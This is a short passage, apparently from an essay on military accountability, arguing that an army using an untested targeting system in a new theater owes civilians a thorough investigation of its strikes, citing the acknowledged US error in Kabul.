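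Civilians are also owed an honest inquiry when something goes wrong. The US military admitted its error in Kabul, but an army won't look for an error if its records list a farmer's truck as a military vehicle. An army that had no time to test a system before using it in a new theater therefore has a stronger duty than usual to investigate what it hit and to tell the families.
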